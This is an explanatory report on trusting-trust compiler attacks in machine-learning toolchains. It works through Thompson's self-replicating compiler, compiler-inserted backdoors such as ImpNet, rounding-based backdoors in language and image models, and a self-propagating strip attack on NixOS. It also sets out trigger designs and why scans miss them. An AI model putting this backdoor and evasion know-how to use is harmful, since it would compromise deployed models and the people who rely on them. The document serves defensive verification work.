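# Trusting-trust compiler attacks and diverse double-compiling in machine-learning toolchains

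## The compiler attack that source review cannot find, and how a model's code reaches the chip

A trusting-trust attack is a compromise in the binary of a build tool, usually a compiler, that reinserts itself whenever someone rebuilds the tool from clean source. A compiler translates source code, the text that programmers write and read, into a binary, the instructions that a processor executes. A corrupt compiler can produce a binary containing malicious code that appears in no source file, so reviewers cannot find it by reading the source.

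Neural networks depend on more compilers than most software does. A model starts as Python code, which a chain of compilers from several organisations must translate into machine code before a graphics processor (GPU) can run it. The last compiler in the chain is a closed-source product from the chip maker NVIDIA. A government that has reviewed a model's code, and perhaps the code of the tools too, still has to determine whether the machine code in its data centre came from the code it reviewed.

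### A trap door that survives recompilation

The idea came out of an attempt to break into Multics, a time-sharing operating system used at the Pentagon and elsewhere. Two US Air Force officers, Paul Karger and Roger Schell, had found that an intruder could plant a trap door, meaning a concealed way in, by patching the binary of a system routine. Such a patch appears in no source listing, but it is lost when somebody recompiles the routine. *Multics Security Evaluation Vulnerability Analysis* (Karger and Schell, 1974) described how an intruder could make a trap door survive recompilation. Most of the privileged core of Multics was written in PL/I, so an intruder could alter the PL/I compiler to detect when it was compiling part of the core and insert a trap door into the output. Because the compiler was also written in PL/I, the altered compiler could recognize its own source and insert the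 same alteration into the next version. Karger and Schell estimated that this would cost perhaps five times as much as their simpler penetrations, and remarked that sums several hundred times larger would still be nominal to a foreign agent.

The Pentagon had relied on recompilation. Its contract required the manufacturer, Honeywell, to hand over source code so that the customer could rebuild the system, as Karger and Schell recalled in *Thirty Years Later* (2002). The two officers described the compiler trap door but did not build one. They instead planted an ordinary binary patch, one instruction short of being harmful, in the Multics development system at MIT. Honeywell then shipped the patch to the Pentagon's machine. Nobody found it until about a year after the evaluation was published, when an audit at a General Motors site ran into an odd error return.

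Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, read about the compiler version and built it. He described it in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), crediting an "Unknown Air Force Document" that he could no longer trace. The lecture develops the attack in three steps.

Thompson began with a program that prints its own source code. The usual method is to keep the program's text in a string with a gap, and to print the string with a copy of itself in the gap. Two properties of such programs mattered to him: they are easy for another program to write, and they can carry any amount of extra text, which they reproduce along with the rest.

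A compiler's binary can hold information that its source no longer states. C programmers write backslash-n for a newline, and the C compiler, itself a C program, handles this with a line that amounts to "backslash-n means backslash-n". This circular definition works because the existing binary already holds the newline's number. Thompson used the vertical tab, backslash-v, to show how such a number gets there. A programmer first writes the number 11 into the compiler's source, compiles it and installs the result. The new binary accepts backslash-v, so the programmer can replace the 11 in the source with backslash-v. From then on, each compiler binary compiles the number into the next, even though no source file contains it.

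A self-hosting compiler is written in the language it compiles, so it can build its own next version. Thompson's last step was to add code to such a compiler that recognised the source of `login`, the program that checks passwords, and compiled it to accept one extra password of his choosing. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have spotted this code, so he added a second piece that recognised the compiler's own source and inserted both pieces into the output, using the self-printing trick to carry a full copy of itself. He compiled this once, installed the binary, and deleted the additions from the source.

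### What Thompson's code looked like

The lecture did not include the program. In March 2023 Thompson told a conference audience that he still had it and that nobody had ever asked him for it. Russ Cox, a developer of the Go programming language, then asked for it and published the code with a commentary in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (Cox, 2023), where he also ran it on an emulator of Sixth Edition Unix.

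Thompson's code is 99 lines of C and a 20-line script. It runs where the compiler reads its input, and it treats each line as plain text. Cox had expected it to work deep inside the compiler, on the compiler's internal representation of the program. When the code reads one particular line of `login`, it appends a few statements to that line. When it reads certain lines of the compiler's source, it adds calls to itself and, at the end of the file, its own source. The compiler also has a mode that prints the text to be translated without translating it, and Thompson's code does nothing in that mode.

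On the emulator, the clean compiler was 10,724 bytes and the corrupted one was 12,918. When Cox compiled the clean source with the corrupted compiler, the resulting compiler was also 12,918 bytes. He installed it, rebuilt both the compiler and `login` from clean source, and used the planted password to log in as root, the account with full control of the system. He then wrote the same attack for the present-day Go compiler, again at the point where it reads source files, and it also survived a rebuild from clean source.

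David Wheeler's doctoral dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), is the standard treatment of the defence. Wheeler calls the condition under which malicious code acts a trigger, and what the code then does a payload. He explains that the attack needs at least two triggers: one for a target the attacker cares about (here the password line in `login`) and one for the compiler itself, whose payload copies the malicious code into the new compiler. Without the second trigger, the next rebuild of the compiler would remove the attack. The attack also depends on going unnoticed.

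Accounts differ on whether the PWB group at Bell Labs noticed when Thompson tried the attack on it. The account from Cox, who compared many tellings of the story, seems the best supported. He found that the group saw its compiler grow each time it compiled itself, and eventually broke the copying and got back to a clean compiler. Thompson recalled in 2023 that the group broke the attack without working out what it was, while Wheeler wrote that nobody ever detected it. The compiler grew because of a bug in the attack code, which added a stray zero byte to itself on every pass. The copy that Cox ran does not have this bug, so defenders should not count on a future attack revealing itself the same way.

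Thompson's triggers match exact lines of text, so a programmer who reworded one of those lines in the compiler would have ended the attack by accident. Wheeler calls this weakness fragility and thinks it helps defenders less than they might hope, because an attacker can plant many narrow triggers, each aimed at a different part of the compiler, and needs only some of them to keep working.

### Why rebuilding from clean source does not help

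Let *s* be the clean source of a self-hosting compiler, and write *c*(*s*) for the binary that some compiler *c* produces from it. An honest compiler *g*, once built from *s*, reproduces itself:

*g*(*s*) = *g*

So does the corrupted compiler *b*:

*b*(*s*) = *b*

The second equation holds because *s* sets off the trigger, and the payload then puts back everything that *s* lacks. Rebuilding from *s* therefore produces *b* every time. In Cox's run, the corrupted compiler needed one extra round of compilation before its output stopped changing, because the binary contained the name of the source file. After that, its output was identical to its own binary, byte for byte.

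That match is a problem because many compiler projects, including GCC, test their compilers this way. They build the compiler with itself, build it again with the result, and compare the two. The test catches many accidental errors, but Wheeler pointed out that a corrupted compiler can pass it, and Cox's corrupted compiler passed an equivalent test.

Wheeler went through the other obvious ways out. Ordinary testing fails because the trigger fires only on a few very particular inputs. Someone could compare the compiler's machine code with its source by hand, but modern compilers are far too large and change too fast. Moving to an interpreted language shifts the problem to the interpreter, which is itself a binary that some compiler produced. Refusing binaries and accepting only source fails if the recipient's own compiler is the corrupt one. A second, unrelated compiler is a better idea, though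 its output will differ from the first compiler's even when both are honest, and deciding whether two different binaries behave alike is, in general, mathematically undecidable. (Wheeler's remedy, diverse double-compiling, gets round this by adding a further round of compilation, after which the bytes should agree.)

The attack can also use tools other than a compiler. Karger and Schell had noted that an assembler, which turns near-machine code into machine code, would work just as well. Thompson added loaders and processor microcode, and warned that the lower the level, the harder such a bug is to detect. A related but cruder attack appeared outside the laboratory in 2009, when the Win32.Induc virus modified installations of the Delphi compiler so that they infected every program they built.

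### From a line of Python to machine code

Thompson's `login` passed through one compiler. A neural network passes through several, and a single operation is enough to see them all. The operation that accounts for most of a network's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, which computes each entry of a matrix *C* from a row of *A* and a column of *B*:

*C*ᵢⱼ = Σₖ *A*ᵢₖ *B*ₖⱼ

In PyTorch and JAX, the two open-source frameworks in which researchers write most models, this multiplication is one short expression. The framework runs on the CPU, the computer's main processor. The multiplication runs on the GPU as a GPU kernel, a small program that has to be produced for that chip and is unrelated to an operating system's kernel.

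PyTorch can compile a model's operations with TorchInductor, the compiler behind `torch.compile`. For a GPU, TorchInductor writes a Python file, as the notes in *TorchInductor: Deep Dive* describe. The file contains kernels in Triton, an open-source language and compiler that generates GPU kernels from Python-like code. A second file, a wrapper, prepares the arguments and calls the kernels. For CPU work, TorchInductor writes C++, which GCC or Clang compiles while the model is running.

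Triton then compiles its kernel through a series of intermediate representations (IRs), the forms a program takes between source and machine code. PyTorch published a walk-through of these stages for a kernel that adds two vectors, and a matrix multiplication follows the same path. Triton first translates the Python function into Triton IR, which does not yet depend on any particular chip. In the vector example, the expression `x + y` becomes an addition over a block of 1,024 numbers. The next form, Triton GPU IR, specifies how the chip's groups of threads divide those numbers. A matrix multiplication starts to differ from an addition at this stage, with special layouts for its operands and for the results from the GPU's matrix hardware. Triton then produces the IR of LLVM, an open-source compiler framework that many compilers use. In LLVM IR, the addition is a plain floating-point `fadd`.

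JAX reaches the same point through XLA, an open-source compiler started at Google and now run by the OpenXLA project. According to OpenXLA's *XLA:GPU Architecture Overview*, the framework first converts the model to StableHLO, a set of about a hundred operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, on arrays of fixed shape. OpenXLA's *XLA:GPU Emitters* describes three ways XLA can then handle an operation. XLA can cut the operation into blocks and pass them to Triton, lower it to LLVM IR itself, or skip code generation and call a ready-made routine from an NVIDIA library such as cuBLAS or cuDNN. For matrix multiplication, the choice is usually between Triton and the library, and XLA makes it with the help of autotuning, which tries out candidates and keeps the fastest.

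LLVM's NVIDIA backend translates the LLVM IR into PTX, whichever compiler produced the IR. PTX is NVIDIA's documented virtual instruction set, an assembly language that no physical processor runs directly. It is still text that a patient person can read. The vector addition appears as `add.f32` followed by the names of three registers.

NVIDIA's GPUs execute machine code called SASS, not PTX. SASS differs from one generation of chips to the next and is largely undocumented. A program called `ptxas` translates PTX into SASS and packs the result into a file called a cubin, short for CUDA binary (CUDA is NVIDIA's platform for GPU computing). NVIDIA calls `ptxas` an assembler, but NVIDIA's *Understanding PTX, the Assembly Language of CUDA GPU Computing* says it behaves more like a compiler. The open-source part of the toolchain ends at `ptxas`. Debian, the Linux distribution, keeps the CUDA Toolkit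 out of its main archive because the binaries come without source code and the licence forbids modifying them, according to its notice for version 12.4.

All of these steps could happen in advance, on a machine that the state controls, but the last compilation can also happen when the program runs. The GPU driver contains a PTX compiler, and an application can carry PTX alongside finished cubins. NVIDIA gives the example of a program that ships with cubins for three older kinds of chip and one piece of PTX. On a newer chip none of the cubins will load, so the driver compiles the PTX when the program starts or when it first needs the kernel. An inspector who had examined every file in that program would not have seen the machine code that ran. The driver's compiler is also closed, and NVIDIA's *End User License Agreement* (2026) covers both the driver and the toolkit.

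The libraries are a different sort of gap, because they arrive with kernels that NVIDIA has already compiled. A multiplication that goes to cuBLAS therefore skips Triton and LLVM. TorchInductor generates nearly all its kernels from scratch, but *TorchInductor*, an early account by its developers, lists matrix multiplication and convolution as the two exceptions. The developers had a template for these but had switched it off at the time in favour of PyTorch's existing routines, which on NVIDIA hardware generally call NVIDIA's libraries. Both frameworks can thus bypass the open compilers for matrix multiplication, the operation that matters most to a model, and the model's source does not show which path a given run will take.

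The last tool is the host compiler, usually GCC or Clang, which produces programs that run on the CPU. TorchInductor, Triton, XLA and LLVM are such programs, and the host compiler builds all but their Python parts. These tools, not the host compiler, then compile the matrix multiplication.

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | Who writes it | Source open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TorchInductor | PyTorch operations | Triton code and a wrapper, or a library call | PyTorch project | Yes |
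| JAX | Python model code | StableHLO | Google and contributors | Yes |
| XLA | StableHLO | Triton IR, LLVM IR or a library call | OpenXLA | Yes |
| Triton | Triton code or Triton IR | LLVM IR | OpenAI and contributors | Yes |
| LLVM's NVIDIA backend | LLVM IR | PTX | LLVM project | Yes |
| `ptxas` | PTX | SASS, in a cubin | NVIDIA | No |
| PTX compiler in the GPU driver | PTX, at run time | SASS | NVIDIA | No |
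| cuBLAS, cuDNN | A library call | Kernels compiled in advance | NVIDIA | No |
| Host compiler | C and C++ source | CPU programs, including the open tools above | GCC and LLVM projects | Yes |

The intermediate forms that a verifier may look at first are weak evidence of whether a compiler is corrupt, because the compiler under suspicion prints them. In 1975, Thompson's code already switched itself off when a user asked to see the compiler's intermediate text. The printouts are still good for understanding a compiler and finding accidental bugs in it, and they are easy to get. Triton keeps each stage of a kernel where a few lines of Python can save it to disk, and a thread on the PyTorch developers' forum, *How can I dump the prims IR, triton code, and ptx code*, lists settings that print the rest.

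A "yes" in the last column of the table therefore means only that a state can read what the tool is supposed to do. The state cannot tell from the source whether the binary on the build machine does that and nothing more. For the rows marked "no", it has no source to compare with the binary. The tools' suppliers, some of them foreign companies, could offer assurances, but a state in this position is trying not to rely on those. It needs to know which of these steps it can verify without taking someone's word.

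## What a corrupted compiler can do to a model

Thompson's payload was a password that opened a Unix machine, but a corrupted neural-network compiler can change what a model does. The compiler receives the model's entire computation graph and produces the code that runs it, so an attacker who controls this step doesn't need to touch the training data, the weights (the numbers that training produces) or the Python code. Researchers have demonstrated such an attack on finished models, but the public evidence of compilers corrupting training so far consists of accidents.

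### A trigger detector added during compilation

Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *ImpNet*, gave the first demonstration of a backdoor that a compiler puts into a neural network. A backdoor here is a hidden behaviour that only a particular input brings out. They worked with TVM, an open-source compiler that does much the same job as XLA, and altered one function near the top of it, `build_module`. The altered function adds a small detector to the model's graph before the rest of TVM translates it. The detector produces a 1 if the input contains the trigger and a 0 if it does not, and the graph multiplies that number into the result. In effect,

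output = (1 − *d*) × (the model's answer) + *d* × (the attacker's answer)

where *d* is the detector's result. On ordinary input *d* is 0, and the model's own answer comes through unchanged.

The trigger is a pattern of repetition. Let *x* be the input, a sequence of words or pixels, and let *s* be a short string of *M* zeros and ones that the attacker has chosen. The trigger is present if there is some value *A* and some starting position Δ such that, for every *i* from 1 to *M*,

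*x*[*i* + Δ] = *A* exactly when *s*[*i*] = 1

The attacker does not have to fix *A* in advance. In English text it can be the word "and", and the gaps between one "and" and the next carry the pattern. Clifford and colleagues show a content filter that flags a threatening message as harmful but passes a version with "and" in the right places. The same pattern works with blank braille characters, which look like spaces in many typefaces. An attacker can add these to any text, though a defender who looks for odd characters will find them. In a picture, the trigger is a patch of 10 by 10 pixels in which each colour value either equals the patch's average or differs from it by one step, which is too little for a person to see.

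How hard such a trigger is to guess depends on its entropy, the number of correct yes-or-no guesses that somebody who knows the style of trigger would need. The text example has 7 "and"s with gaps of up to 9 words, and the image patch has one bit for each pixel in each of three colours:

text: log₂(9⁷) ≈ 22 bits

image: 10 × 10 × 3 = 300 bits

The text pattern does not occur anywhere in Wikipedia, so ordinary test data would almost certainly never set off the backdoor. But the pattern has only about 4.8 million possible combinations (22 bits), and a defender who knew the style could try them all. Clifford and colleagues claim only that the text trigger would get past a casual defender. The image trigger has about 10⁹⁰ possible combinations, which is too many to search.

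ImpNet's backdoor worked on every input that contained the trigger and did not reduce accuracy on clean inputs. BadNets, an early backdoor that works through poisoned training data, succeeded about 93% of the time and lowered accuracy by 2.4%. The two experiments used different models and data, so the comparison is rough. A network has to learn a backdoor from poisoned data and does so imprecisely, whereas ImpNet's detector is ordinary program logic that either matches the pattern or does not.

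### Why the usual inspections miss it

Most defences against backdoors examine something that this one does not alter. Filtering the training samples, scanning the weights and reading the model's source code all fail because the compiler leaves these unchanged. Retraining the model does not help either, since the compiler adds the detector again the next time it runs. Some methods probe the model as a black box to reconstruct the trigger, but the trigger's high entropy makes it hard to find. Metamorphic testing changes a model in ways that should not affect its outputs and checks that they stay the same. It is good at finding compiler bugs, but a backdoored model passes because the backdoor stays inactive in every variant. A cryptographic signature on the model shows who released it but gives no assurance about the compiler they used.

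A more promising defense is to run the model twice, once on the original input and once with slight random noise added to break up the trigger, and to treat a large difference between the outputs as suspicious. This doubles the computation needed to run the model, and Clifford and colleagues expect that an attacker could get around this defense with a trigger that tolerates noise.

The remaining option is to inspect the machine code. Clifford and colleagues did this for the language model BERT, using the reverse-engineering tool Ghidra. The program's top-level control flow looked the same as a clean model's. One function further down called three extra functions, which together added about 600 lines to its 12,000, in a program of some tens of thousands of lines. The extra functions had names such as "sliding window" that might make an analyst curious, but an attacker who ships a finished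 binary can remove the names, and 114 functions in that binary already had no informative name. They concluded that someone who knows this precise attack could find it, but that nobody should count on finding it otherwise.

*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025), a survey from the Alan Turing Institute, cites a user study in which only 37% of professional reviewers noticed a malicious branch in a model's graph, even though it was in plain view.

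Whether a check on the compiler would have caught ImpNet depends on how the attacker altered the compiler. If a user installed a corrupt compiler binary whose published source is clean, diverse double-compiling should expose the mismatch, because it tests whether a binary matches its source. An attacker could also contribute a new hardware backend or optimisation pass with the backdoor written into it. Binary and source would then match, and only a person reading the new code line by line would find the problem, because automatic analysers look for mistakes such as buffer overflows and this code has none. A user who downloads a model that somebody else has compiled has no compiler to check, and has to reject the binary and compile the model again.

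Clifford and colleagues urge people who run safety-critical models to reject both precompiled models and proprietary compilers that nobody can verify. Taken literally, this advice rules out `ptxas`, NVIDIA's own assembler, and every NVIDIA GPU that runs code assembled by it.

ImpNet shows that malicious logic running inside a machine-learning compiler can insert a backdoor into a model, which is half of a trusting-trust attack. It does not show the other half, in which the logic hides and propagates itself. The alteration to `build_module` is in a Python file that anyone with the installation can open, and it does not copy itself into the next version of TVM. Whether a machine-learning compiler has any way to do so depends on which tools build which.

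### An honest compiler and a malicious model

A state could verify every compiler in the chain and still deploy a backdoored model. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) showed how this can happen with official, unaltered compilers.

Their attack exploits rounding. A computer stores a real number with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Take a machine that keeps three significant digits and must add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts from the left, 1,004 rounds to 1,000, and the second 4 disappears the same way, leaving 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Compilers reorder and merge operations all the time to make models faster. In one small example, Chen and colleagues watched TVM turn the first of these formulas into the second:

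((0.1*x* + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1.0 → 0.1*x* + 0.2

On paper the two are equal. In floating-point arithmetic they can differ in the last digits.

How much this matters depends on what "the same model" means, which Chen and colleagues define in three ways. Here *M*(*x*) denotes the scores the original model gives to each possible answer on input *x*, and *C*(*x*) denotes the compiled model's scores. The model's decision, written argmax, is the answer with the highest score.

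- Semantic equivalence: *M*(*x*) = *C*(*x*) for every possible input.
- Decision equivalence: argmax *M*(*x*) = argmax *C*(*x*) for every possible input.
- Observable decision equivalence: argmax *M*(*x*) = argmax *C*(*x*) for every input in some finite test set.

Researchers compiled three image classifiers with PyTorch's compiler, TVM and ONNX Runtime, on a CPU and on a GPU, and ran 100 test images through each. The scores always changed slightly, with the largest difference in each setting between about 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹², but the decisions never changed. The compilers therefore always failed the strictest definition of equivalence, which requires identical scores, but met the loosest, which requires only the same decisions on the tested images. This is why nobody worries about them in normal use. Users care about decision equivalence, which requires the same decision on every possible input,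 but testing can't establish it because there are too many inputs.

The attacker publishes a model and has no access to the victim's tools. The attacker splits the network at its first activation layer, where each unit passes a number on only if it is above a threshold. The attacker designs a trigger that raises some of those numbers, then compares their values in the original and compiled models and sets the threshold between them. Suppose a unit computes 0.5000001 on a triggered input before compilation and 0.5000003 afterwards. With the threshold at 0.5000002, the unit is off in the original model and on in the compiled one. The attacker then fine-tunes the later layers to give the chosen wrong answer when such units are on.

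Chen and colleagues tried this on six image models with the same three compilers and two kinds of hardware. Before compilation, the trigger worked no more often than chance, and four standard backdoor detectors scored the models close to clean ones. After compilation, the trigger worked on 96.6% to 100% of inputs (rounded up to 100% in the paper's abstract). On clean inputs, the original and compiled models agreed at least 99.9% of the time. The attack also worked with TensorRT, NVIDIA's compiler for finished models, and on two modest-sized language models.

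Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) later extended the idea to larger language models in *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations*. They built backdoors into seven open models, the largest with about 8 billion parameters. The backdoors activate only when the prompt contains a certain token and the model is run with an optimisation such as TorchInductor. Average success ranged from 61.7% to 95.4% depending on the optimisation, though the lower figure is less impressive than it sounds because all four test tasks were two-way decisions. Making a model sensitive to whether it has been optimised takes only a small edit, which covered 2.44% of one weight matrix in the smallest Llama model they used. Further fine-tuning then ties that sensitivity to the attacker's answer.

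Diverse double-compiling does not defend against any of this, because the compiler's binary matches its source. Reading the source would not help either, because the reordering it openly contains is a legitimate optimisation. The malicious part is in the model's weights, which the compiler treats as data.

Compiling the model with a second compiler would not reliably expose the attack either. Chen and colleagues tuned one backdoor to PyTorch's compiler on a GPU, where it succeeded 99.8% of the time. Under the other five combinations of compiler and hardware, the success rate was 10.8%, close to chance for a ten-class task, so a verifier who tested the model under any of those five would have found nothing wrong.

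A state should therefore run its safety tests on the compiled model, on the hardware and with the settings that it will use in service. This removes the difference between the tested model and the deployed one, on which the attack depends. The compiled model may still contain a backdoor, but it would be an ordinary one, which a tester has some chance of catching. Detection is harder in compiled models because compilers typically remove the machinery for computing gradients, which some detection methods need. Defences applied to the model also offer partial protection. Fine-tuning cut the attack's success rate in three of Chen and colleagues' models from about 100% to between 5% and 24%, which was still above the level of clean models. Wang and colleagues report three defences, the strongest of which left a success rate of at most 2%.

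Chen and colleagues also tested models that nobody had tampered with. They took 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and searched for inputs on which the top two scores were so close that a tiny change in rounding could change the decision. In 31 models, they found such an input and could reduce it to a set of pixels that still flipped the decision at least 80% of the time when they randomised the rest of the picture. They call these natural triggers, but the term slightly overstates the threat, because the pixel sets are large and the method looks for ties between whichever two answers are close, which gives an attacker little control over the result. The finding confirms that popular models fall short of decision equivalence, and that passing a test set does not establish it.

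### How a small error spreads through training

Both kinds of attack act on a finished model. Clifford and colleagues say that compilation for training, which their map of attack points leaves out, also has attack vectors.

Errors from a corrupted compiler can accumulate during training, because each step starts from the weights the previous step produced. Compiled kernels compute a gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust those weights. In the simplest case, errors of size ε with random signs mostly cancel, adding up to roughly ε√*n* after *n* steps. If the errors all point the same way, they add up to ε*n*. Over 10,000 steps, the totals are about 100ε and 10,000ε respectively. Replacing the compiler after the run does not repair the weights.

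A well-documented accident illustrates the process. For more than two years, people training GPT-2, a small and old language model, reported that training ran normally for several thousand steps before the loss (the measure of error that training tries to reduce) suddenly shot up. This happened when they combined two common ways of saving time and memory: flash attention, an efficient algorithm for the part of the network that relates words to one another, and BF16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only 7 bits of fraction. Users had workarounds but no explanation until Qiu and Yao (2025) traced the cause in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*.

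They recorded the exact sequence of training data in a run that failed, so that they could replay it, and then swapped parts of the computation in and out. Using flash attention in the second of the twelve layers alone was enough to cause the collapse, and replacing it in that layer alone was enough to prevent it. Within that layer, the problem was a quantity called δ, which the algorithm calculates for each token *T* from the attention output *O* and its gradient *dO*:

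δ[*T*] = Σᵢ *dO*[*T*, *i*] · *O*[*T*, *i*]

Rounding *O* to BF16 makes δ slightly wrong. If δ′ is the rounded version, the gradient for one of the layer's weight matrices is off by

α Σ_T (δ′[*T*] − δ[*T*]) · *R*_T

where α is a constant and *R*_T is a matrix that depends on the token. This would be harmless if the terms cancelled. They did not cancel, because the matrices *R*_T looked much alike from token to token and from step to step, and because the sum of the differences δ′ − δ over each step stayed positive on balance. Each step therefore pushed the weights a little further in the same direction.

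The bias came from rounding. When several attention probabilities in a row of the calculation are exactly 1 and the numbers they multiply are mostly negative, the sums tend to round in one direction. In one addition that Qiu and Yao traced, the true result was about −4.7040 and the stored result was −4.71875. Their repair shifts a constant inside the calculation so that no probability equals exactly 1. The repaired algorithm gives the same answers as the old one in exact arithmetic, and a small GPT-2 trained with it in BF16 for 600,000 steps without a collapse.

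No compiler was at fault here. The failure appeared on two kinds of NVIDIA GPU and on a Huawei chip, and Qiu and Yao caution that they studied a single failure in a single family of models. But it shows that a kernel can ruin a training run even when it is mathematically identical to one that works, and much of what an optimising compiler does is choose between mathematically identical versions of a kernel. An attacker could therefore probably use a corrupt compiler to cause such a collapse, and engineers would probably put it down to bad luck with numerical precision, at least for a while. A subtler bias that weakened a model without crashing the run would be harder to notice, but nobody appears to have shown publicly that it can be done.

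### How long a compiler fault can go unnoticed

Engineers notice an exploding loss immediately, even if it takes them years to explain it. Faults that are harder to notice are a greater worry. The best public account of one concerns inference, the running of a finished model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how a bug in XLA:TPU, the version of XLA that produces code for Google's TPU chips, made its Claude models' answers worse.

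A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then picking one. In December 2024 Anthropic noticed that its software sometimes dropped the most probable token, and it added a workaround. The cause turned out to be a mismatch in precision. The model computed probabilities in 16 bits, but the XLA compiler converted some of the operations to 32 bits for speed, as it is designed to do under a setting that is on by default. Different parts of the program could then rank different tokens first.

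In late August 2025 Anthropic deployed a proper fix and removed the workaround, which exposed a second fault that the workaround had accidentally masked. Anthropic used an approximate routine to find the most probable tokens quickly, and XLA:TPU miscompiled it, so it sometimes returned completely wrong results. The fault appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and it also depended on which operations ran before and after the routine and whether debugging tools were on. Inspection could therefore hide the bug, as with Thompson's attack, although here the effect was unintentional. The same code gave correct results on a CPU.

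Anthropic rolled the change back for one model on 4 September, after about a week and a half in service, and for another on 12 September, after about two and a half weeks. Its standard evaluations had missed the fault, partly because the model often recovers from an isolated mistake. User complaints led to the investigation. Two unrelated bugs were degrading answers in the same weeks and made the fault harder to diagnose, so these durations are only a rough guide to how long a compiler fault would last on its own. However, no one had tried to hide this fault, and millions of users were seeing the model's output. A training run has no such users to notice errors, and a saboteur could make the fault rarer.

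### Payloads shown and payloads inferred

Childress and colleagues treat compilers as one of several places where an attacker can add malicious structure to a model, and some of the attacks they survey would suit a compiler well. Servers usually process several users' requests together in a batch. Researchers have built model architectures with hidden branches that let one user in a batch read, overwrite or influence another user's output. A compiler could presumably add the same branches. It could also attack the host machine instead of the model, since much of these compilers' output is ordinary CPU code. Clifford and colleagues mention an earlier attack on a machine-learning runtime that was meant to cause side effects on the host, such as creating a file. Such an attack could naturally be extended to copy out a model's weights.

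There is little evidence from real deployments. Childress and colleagues report that a commercial scanner raised 352,000 warnings about 51,700 models on Hugging Face, some of them for suspicious branches in the model's graph. They acknowledge that no public analysis has shown that any of those branches can be triggered, so it is unclear how many are attacks.

A brief search of the research literature found no public demonstration of a compiler sabotaging a large training run. This is weak evidence of safety, because few people seem to have attempted one, and a laboratory that suffered such an attack might not know it or might not publish.

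Someone has already sabotaged calculations this way outside machine learning. Security Affairs' *Fast16* describes malware that altered high-precision calculation programs as Windows loaded them, so that they produced small, systematic errors. It mainly targeted programs built with Intel's compilers. SecurityWeek dates its use to an attack in 2005, some years before Stuxnet, and reports that the security firm SentinelOne found signs of a possible American origin. Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026) examines the function aimed at physics simulations. Fast16 patched finished programs and did not involve a corrupted compiler or AI, but it suggests that a state might consider subtle numerical sabotage worthwhile.

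| Payload | Closest public evidence | Shown through a corrupt compiler? |
|---|---|---|
| Give the attacker's answer when a trigger appears | Clifford and colleagues' altered TVM | Yes |
| Read or change another user's output in the same batch | Malicious architectures in Childress and colleagues' survey | No, inferred |
| Act on the host machine, for example to copy out weights | An attack on a machine-learning runtime that could create files | No, inferred |
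| Degrade answers now and then | Accidental: Anthropic's XLA:TPU bug | No, inferred |
| Make a training run collapse | Accidental: the rounding bias that Qiu and Yao traced | No, inferred |
| Weaken a model, or plant a backdoor in its weights, during training | None found for compilers | No, inferred |

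## Mapping which tools build which, and where an attack can copy itself

Thompson's corrupt compiler could infect its own successor because it built that successor, but ImpNet's altered TVM never had that opportunity. To find where a training stack gives an attacker this opportunity, a verifier needs a map of which programs make or alter which others. The map has to include more than compilers, because a recent experiment got Thompson's result with a much simpler tool.

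### An attack that copies itself without a compiler

In *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation*, Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built a complete trusting-trust attack around `strip`, a small utility that removes debugging symbols and other dispensable information from finished programs and never reads source code. They targeted NixOS, a Linux distribution that builds its packages from precise recipes. NixOS starts from a bootstrap seed of about twenty prebuilt programs, including a C compiler and `strip`. It uses these to build a standard toolchain in several stages, rebuilding `strip` more than once. The final toolchain contains no reference to the seed.

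The attacker in this experiment may replace one program in the seed but may not touch any source code or recipe. Malka and colleagues added a short piece of code to the end of the seed's `strip` and changed the program's starting address, so that the added code runs first and the genuine `strip` runs afterwards. When NixOS later rebuilds `strip`, the compiler turns clean source into a clean program. A tidying step then runs the old `strip` over everything the build has just produced, which includes the new `strip`, and the added code copies itself across. If strip₀ is the copy in the seed, the infection travels like this:

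strip₀ → strip₁ → strip₂ → …

Every copy after the first came from unmodified source. The tidying step also runs on nearly every other package, so the same code ends up in programs unrelated to building software.

The harmless payload made infected programs print a one-line message when they started, except during builds, where the message could have made tests fail. Malka and colleagues then built a complete graphical installer for NixOS, with 1,199 package outputs, without any build failures. Of the 3,791 programs in it that a user can start from the command line, 3,790 printed the message. The exception was Firefox, whose build recipe turns stripping off. The installer also passed all of NixOS's functional tests, which use a virtual machine to perform tasks such as installing the system. The infected programs came from C, Rust, Go and Lua projects and included the Python interpreter, which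 runs the Python parts of PyTorch, JAX and Triton.

The added code works on the format of finished program files, so unlike Thompson's attack, this one does not break when a programmer rewords the source. The prototype cannot infect shared libraries, which hold most of the machine code in PyTorch, Triton and XLA, and it may not work on distributions that don't strip programs by default. Malka and colleagues regard their restrictions on file types as simplifications, not basic limits. They also deliberately made the attack easy to spot. A real attacker could have it copy itself only into new versions of `strip` and do nothing else until it reached its target, perhaps years later.

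### What a tool needs in order to carry the attack

Malka and colleagues give three conditions for a tool to carry such an attack:

- The build trusts a ready-made copy of the tool before it builds the tool from source.
- An old copy of the tool modifies the new copy.
- The new copy later does the same to its own successor.

They call the step from an old copy of a tool to its replacement a successor edge. In their attack, this edge is the old `strip` stripping the new one.

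They then checked close to forty utilities that the NixOS build calls by name. One other, `patchelf`, clearly meets all three conditions. It corrects the library paths inside newly built programs, and when NixOS rebuilds `patchelf`, an old copy corrects the paths in the new one. The copying tools `install` and `cp` are plausible carriers, since an old `install` often copies the new `install` into place, but this depends on how each package installs itself. Malka and colleagues rule out `make`, `tar`, `sed` and most of the rest because these do not normally rewrite finished programs.

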